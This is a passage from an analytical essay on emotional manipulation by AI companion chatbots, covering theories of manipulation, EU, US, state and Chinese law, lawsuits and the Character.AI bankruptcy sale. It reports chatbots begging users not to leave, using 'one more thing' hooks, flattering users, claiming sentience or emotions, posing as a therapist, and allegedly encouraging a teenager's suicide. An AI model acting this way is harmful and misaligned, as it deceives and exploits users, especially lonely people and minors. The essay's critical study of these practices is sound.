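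Companies could measure their products better by asking users a week later whether advice had worked out, or whether they were happy with the time they had spent. The timing matters because, in the British trial, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded while attachment to it grew. These surveys are slower and more expensive than counting clicks, and many people won't answer them. Keeping a feature that shortens sessions is a bigger sacrifice, especially for a business that sells advertising or charges by the message.

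### What outsiders can check

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI now mention manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models. Some companies have gone further. Google DeepMind published manipulation test results with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI says it tests for sycophancy and may hold back a model that fails, and Anthropic has trained Claude to flatter people less when they ask about relationships.

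Outside tests such as ImpactBench cover recent models from all three, and their results are much less favorable than a policy document. But these tests mostly examine the model rather than the finished product. Kran and colleagues point out that outsiders can't systematically test the private system prompts that shape a commercial chatbot. Outside testers also lack accounts with months of memories. The farewell audit did test finished companion apps, but after only a few messages with each.

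The developers' own experiments would fill much of this gap. A company that gives one group of users a companion that acts needier, or a second notification each evening, knows how much longer they stayed and how many more of them paid. It may also have asked how they felt. Outsiders can see that evidence only if the company publishes it or can be forced to disclose it.

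## When influence counts as manipulation, and what the law forbids

A developer can measure how long a needy goodbye and a plain one each keep users talking, but those measurements can't settle whether using the needy one is wrong or illegal. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and laws differ along similar lines. Some laws depend on what the company intended, some depend on what happened to the user, and a few ban specific designs.

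### Hidden, unreasoned or careless

De Freitas's team tested replies that a companion app might give when a user says goodbye, including "Please don't leave, I need you!" People rated that reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. An account of manipulation should explain why it is more manipulative, or why those people were mistaken.

In an influential account, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The plea was one of the most offensive farewells, but it fits this description poorly because the user can see that it is meant to keep her. The company's commercial interest is less visible, but anyone who pays for a subscription can guess at it. The "one more thing" hook, the most effective farewell, fits better. Someone who stays to hear the one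 more thing may think she is merely curious, and in the experiment the hook didn't make people want to quit the app.

Another test is whether the influence bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The plea seems to qualify because it appeals to pity and good manners. But pity can also be a way of noticing a good reason. If a friend says "please don't leave" on the night her father died, feeling sorry for her is part of understanding why to stay.

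The app's plea differs because the reason it gives is false. There is no good evidence that the software needs the user or suffers when she closes it. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to give someone a mistaken belief, a misplaced emotion or a desire she has no reason for. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, likewise finds deception or trickery in the definitions used in medicine, politics and law. On this view the plea is manipulative because it invites guilt about a harm that isn't happening. A user who knows this may still feel guilty, and her guilt is misplaced even though her belief is correct.

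On the third account, manipulation depends on the manipulator's attitude. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022), argues that a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any good reasons. This explains why the same words can be honest from a friend and manipulative from an app. Suppose a company tests fifty farewell messages and keeps the one that produces the longest sessions. That message might be charming, or even true, but the company picked it without asking whether users had any reason to stay.

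Klenk's account fits commercial chatbots best, because companies can now choose words by testing them on a large scale. But it may be too broad. A newspaper that tests its headlines for clicks is also careless in Klenk's sense, yet most people would sooner call that irritating than manipulative. The account also requires someone who chose the words, and it isn't obvious who that is if a model came up with "please don't leave" unprompted.

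### Why intent is the hard point

The user reads the same plea whether an employee wrote it, training favoured it or the model improvised it in character. Anyone who defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude has to tell these cases apart.

Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed, and the wording of its replies won't settle the question, but it may not need settling. A cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole nest of hungry chicks, and its foster parents bring food to match. The call spread because it worked, whether or not the chick means to deceive them, and training can favour a chatbot's plea for the user to stay in the same way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm as separate concepts. A system whose training rewards long sessions has an incentive to stop people leaving, whether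 or not it can intend to.

An incentive alone does not justify blame, however. Blame for a chatbot's behavior has to fall on people, who can be more or less at fault. A company that releases a model with clingy behavior nobody foresaw has made a mistake. If its staff then see that the behavior keeps people talking and leave it in for that reason, the company has chosen it and is more at fault.

This makes knowledge a more useful test than intent, but a knowledge test also rewards companies for not checking how their products behave. A fair standard would therefore also hold companies responsible for what they should have checked. It is easy to test how a product responds when users say goodbye, so a provider whose product begs them to stay can't easily claim it had no way of knowing.

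### Banal deception

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for illusions so ordinary and useful that people stop noticing them, even while helping to maintain them. A woman who asks her AI companion how its day went doesn't necessarily believe that it experienced a day. Asking makes the conversation nicer, and she will enjoy the answer more easily if she doesn't dwell on how it was produced.

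*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea of banal deception to chatbots. It contrasts this approach with the usual research on dark patterns, which looks for visible tricks such as a misleading button. A chatbot's friendliness and ease of use both help people and mislead them, so there may be no separate trick to find. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) adds that this deception arises from the setting rather than from a process inside the AI, and that designers can arrange the setting to play on people's biases. Banal deception doesn't require anyone to lie, which removes part of the difficulty about intent.

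If the user helps to produce the illusion, she seems partly responsible for what follows. Narwane and colleagues connect this difficulty to the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's term for cases in which a learning system behaves in ways that the usual rules of liability don't cover. They admit that it may seem harsh to call users complicit, but hope that education and warning tools can help people who recognise their own part take back some control.

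The best reply is that a user can take part in the conversation without controlling it. A magician's audience also cooperates in being fooled, but nobody would blame the audience if he picked their pockets during the show. The user contributes her imagination, but the company decides whether the chatbot may claim to need her, can change that for every customer at once, and collects the subscription fee. Education also looks like a weak remedy, because teaching people about dark patterns in advance had little effect in the experiment by Poonsiriwong's team.

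Narwane and colleagues stretch the idea of banal harm in their main example, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide. An agreeable manner may well be banal, but the parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, which would be a specific failure that a company could prevent. Calling the whole episode banal risks making it sound like an unavoidable result of friendly conversation. The paper's practical proposal is sounder. It recommends that auditors follow interactions over a long period instead of examining screenshots.

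### Adults who choose a fiction

Some users need no protection from the illusion because they bought it on purpose. An adult who pays for a jealous vampire boyfriend knows roughly what she is getting, and would be disappointed if he didn't mind her leaving. On this view, a companion is a kind of interactive novel, and a regulator has no more business editing its farewells than editing a romance. This argument is serious because many users do know that the story is made up and get something from it, like the traveller who felt less alone after her companion invented a business trip.

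The argument doesn't cover people who have lost track of the fiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had gone through such spirals. All of them came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot had claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These people were included because something had gone badly wrong, so the study can't show how many ordinary users are confused. But its findings suggest that a chatbot can weaken users' awareness that the character is fictional, which the argument relies on.

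A stronger reply is that even if the user knows the story is fiction, agreeing to it is different from agreeing to have her decisions influenced. When she types "I have to sleep", she is briefly speaking outside the story, and the vampire's reply affects whether she actually sleeps. Cliffhangers in novels also keep people awake, but they are the same for every reader and don't respond to her attempt to stop. An optional setting for dramatic goodbyes would let adults agree to that influence as well as to the story.

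### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. It carries the AI Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), which sets out the ban, a practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions.

| Part | What has to be true | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
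|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Not subliminal, but arguably deceptive, since nothing needs the user |
| Purpose or effect | The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially | An effect is enough |
| Distortion | It appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | She stays longer, but probably could still judge for herself |
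| Significant harm | The practice causes it, or is reasonably likely to | Half a minute of extra conversation is not significant harm |

The Act's wording on intent is awkward. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must mean the technique to be manipulative, while "or the effect" means that nobody has to want the result. The Act's preamble says that a provider need not intend the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider wanting it to. A company therefore can't rely on good intentions, though the meaning of "purposefully" is still open to argument.

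Most ordinary companion design falls outside the ban because of its last requirement, harm. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, but somebody would have to prove that harm and link it to the technique. In the four-week trial by Kirk's team, warmer chatbots produced more attachment but no detectable change in depression or loneliness. Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent the damage that months of conversation can do, because each exchange seems insignificant alone. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the provision was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

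Article 5(1)(b) does not require a particular technique. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, though the harm must again be significant. Loneliness is not on that list, but a lonely person may fall into one of the listed categories. Both provisions would apply much more readily to a character that threatened suicide to stop a fourteen-year-old from leaving.

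A high threshold makes sense for a flat ban with very large fines, and the preamble says that lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. But a threshold this high leaves everyday cases to other laws.

### Two European proposals

In the autumn of 2026 the Commission proposed two laws with lower thresholds. The EU KIDS Act, presented on 17 September, would bar AI companions that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to Roeingh, the duty would extend to general chatbots. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Providers would have to test for dependence, which may take months to appear. Roeingh asks how they could do that, and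 the research offers no short test that would satisfy a court.

The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November and would protect adults too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That wording does not mention intent or significant harm, so a plea improvised by a model could break the rule even if nobody planned it, provided that the plea counts as part of how the trader operates its interface. Companies may well contest that, because the proposal was written with menus and buttons in mind. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and could add new designs to a list of patterns that are always unfair.

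In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the Act's ideas but want parts of its text clarified. They leave open how well it would protect people who use AI agents. Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on them. The Digital Fairness Act would apply only a year after it entered into force.

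### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms. The Act works differently from Article 5.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone was harmed. This standard fits advertising claims, such as Replika's "a companion that truly cares", better than it fits a program's plea, such as "I need you". A company would argue that the plea is fiction and that no reasonable customer takes it literally.

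A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A small injury to a great many people can count as substantial. If users said goodbye to an app a million times a day and each plea kept them for 26 seconds, the average in De Freitas's experiment, they would lose more than 7,000 hours daily. But under FTC policy, emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count as substantial injury, and a user can avoid the loss by closing the window. The agency has been most successful where a design costs people money. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime subscriptions without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

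Advocacy groups have asked the FTC to apply these tests to AI companions. In January 2025 they sent it a 67-page complaint about Replika's marketing and design, though filing a complaint does not prove its allegations.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. It asked how they evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions and what they do to limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders also cover user engagement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so they could reveal internal experiments that outsiders can't see. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse anyone. DLA Piper warns that such studies often take years to produce a public report. The agency's October 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI belong to a separate investigation into safety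 incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### Companion laws in New York, California and China

American states have moved faster. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), counts about 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. New York and California acted first, in 2025. China's rules on human-like AI services start from a different idea, which appears in the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025.

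| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (draft of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 5 November 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published for comment in December 2025 |
| Telling users it is AI | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | When a reasonable person might think it human; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours | Clear notice, and a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use |
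| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to detect it and refer the user to help | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user to help | A person takes over the conversation |
| Emotional manipulation | No rule | No general rule | Bans emotional traps, and bans dependence as a design goal |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule, but break reminders for known minors | Users must have an easy way out, and the provider must not obstruct it |
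| Who enforces | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation | State regulators |

Neither American law would stop a companion from begging an adult to stay. Both mainly require notices and crisis procedures, and notices do little for people who already know they are talking to an AI. Legislators may have preferred these requirements because they are easy to check and don't require anyone to define manipulation. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the California bill after changes that the industry had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

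The Chinese draft is the only one of the three that deals with the plea directly. It forbids the provider to get in a user's way once she says she wants to leave, which avoids the questions about intent and harm. The draft's other demands are more troubling. A provider that must assess users' emotions and dependence has to monitor their most private conversations, and a ban on "emotional traps" gives officials a lot of discretion.

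JCOTS recommends that Virginia ban designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying, a rule close to China's exit rule. The ban would apply to all users and all chatbots, because JCOTS found no useful policy distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants that people use for company. Some newer state laws already limit manipulative design for minors.

In the United States, companies can challenge such rules by arguing that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech, and users might claim a right to hear them. An exit rule may be easier to defend than a ban on certain sentences because it applies after the user has asked to stop listening, but courts need not accept that distinction.

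The best-known state lawsuits rest on older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character named Emilie that claimed to be a "Doctor of Psychiatry", which the state treats as practising medicine without a licence. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, claiming that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led people to believe it had clinical expertise. Only Kentucky's complaint is mainly about exploiting ordinary psychology, since the other two concern false credentials, which are much easier to prove.

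### Allegations, settlements and findings

Families have brought the most serious cases. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were true, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s later that year, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states.

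The settlements did not establish legal liability for emotionally designed products, because no court decided whether the chatbot caused a death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and badly damage its reputation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, nonetheless lists the settlements among events "establishing concrete legal liability" for these products.

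The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen when he died, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT drew him into a harmful psychological dependence and gave him explicit instructions and encouragement for his suicide, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether repeated referrals to a hotline outweigh months of supportive conversation, and the full chat logs would matter more than either side's excerpts. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

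In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for breaches of privacy law. It had provisionally blocked the app in 2023 over risks to children. The authority found that Luka had processed personal data without a proper legal basis, had poorly explained its use of that data to users, and had no effective check on their age. A chatbot with no emotional appeal could have received the same fine for these breaches, although the decision is often cited as a ruling against emotional AI.

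| Matter | Status | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Settled, from January 2026 | Nothing about cause or fault |
| Raine family and others against OpenAI | Allegation, which OpenAI denies | Nothing yet |
| Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI; Florida against OpenAI | Allegation | Nothing yet |
| FTC inquiry into companions | Study | No accusation |
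| Italian authority against Luka | Finding, with a €5 million fine | Breaches of data protection law |

None of these is a finding that a chatbot manipulated somebody. The nearest precedent is a California social media case, cited by JCOTS, in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. It suggests that American courts will consider a product's design separately from the content users see on it. Social networks often argue that other people wrote the harmful material, but a chatbot company can't easily use that argument because its own model wrote the replies.

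### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy before any court had ruled on its design. It filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits evidently contributed, but how much is unclear from that phrase. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws.

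On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, describes the bidder as a mystery company. The bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and says the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Disney would pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

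Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes its users' conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected to the sale of user data. Their filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data.

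Character.AI replies that it is not selling to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the app running, users will keep their chats, and no accounts of under-18s will transfer. This partly answers the objection, since existing users probably want to keep their characters and histories, and closing the app would cause some of them real grief. But leaving out minors' accounts would not remove what the models had already learned from minors' chats, if the company trained on them. The sale would also give the secrets that adults told a chatbot playing a therapist to a company those adults may never have heard of.
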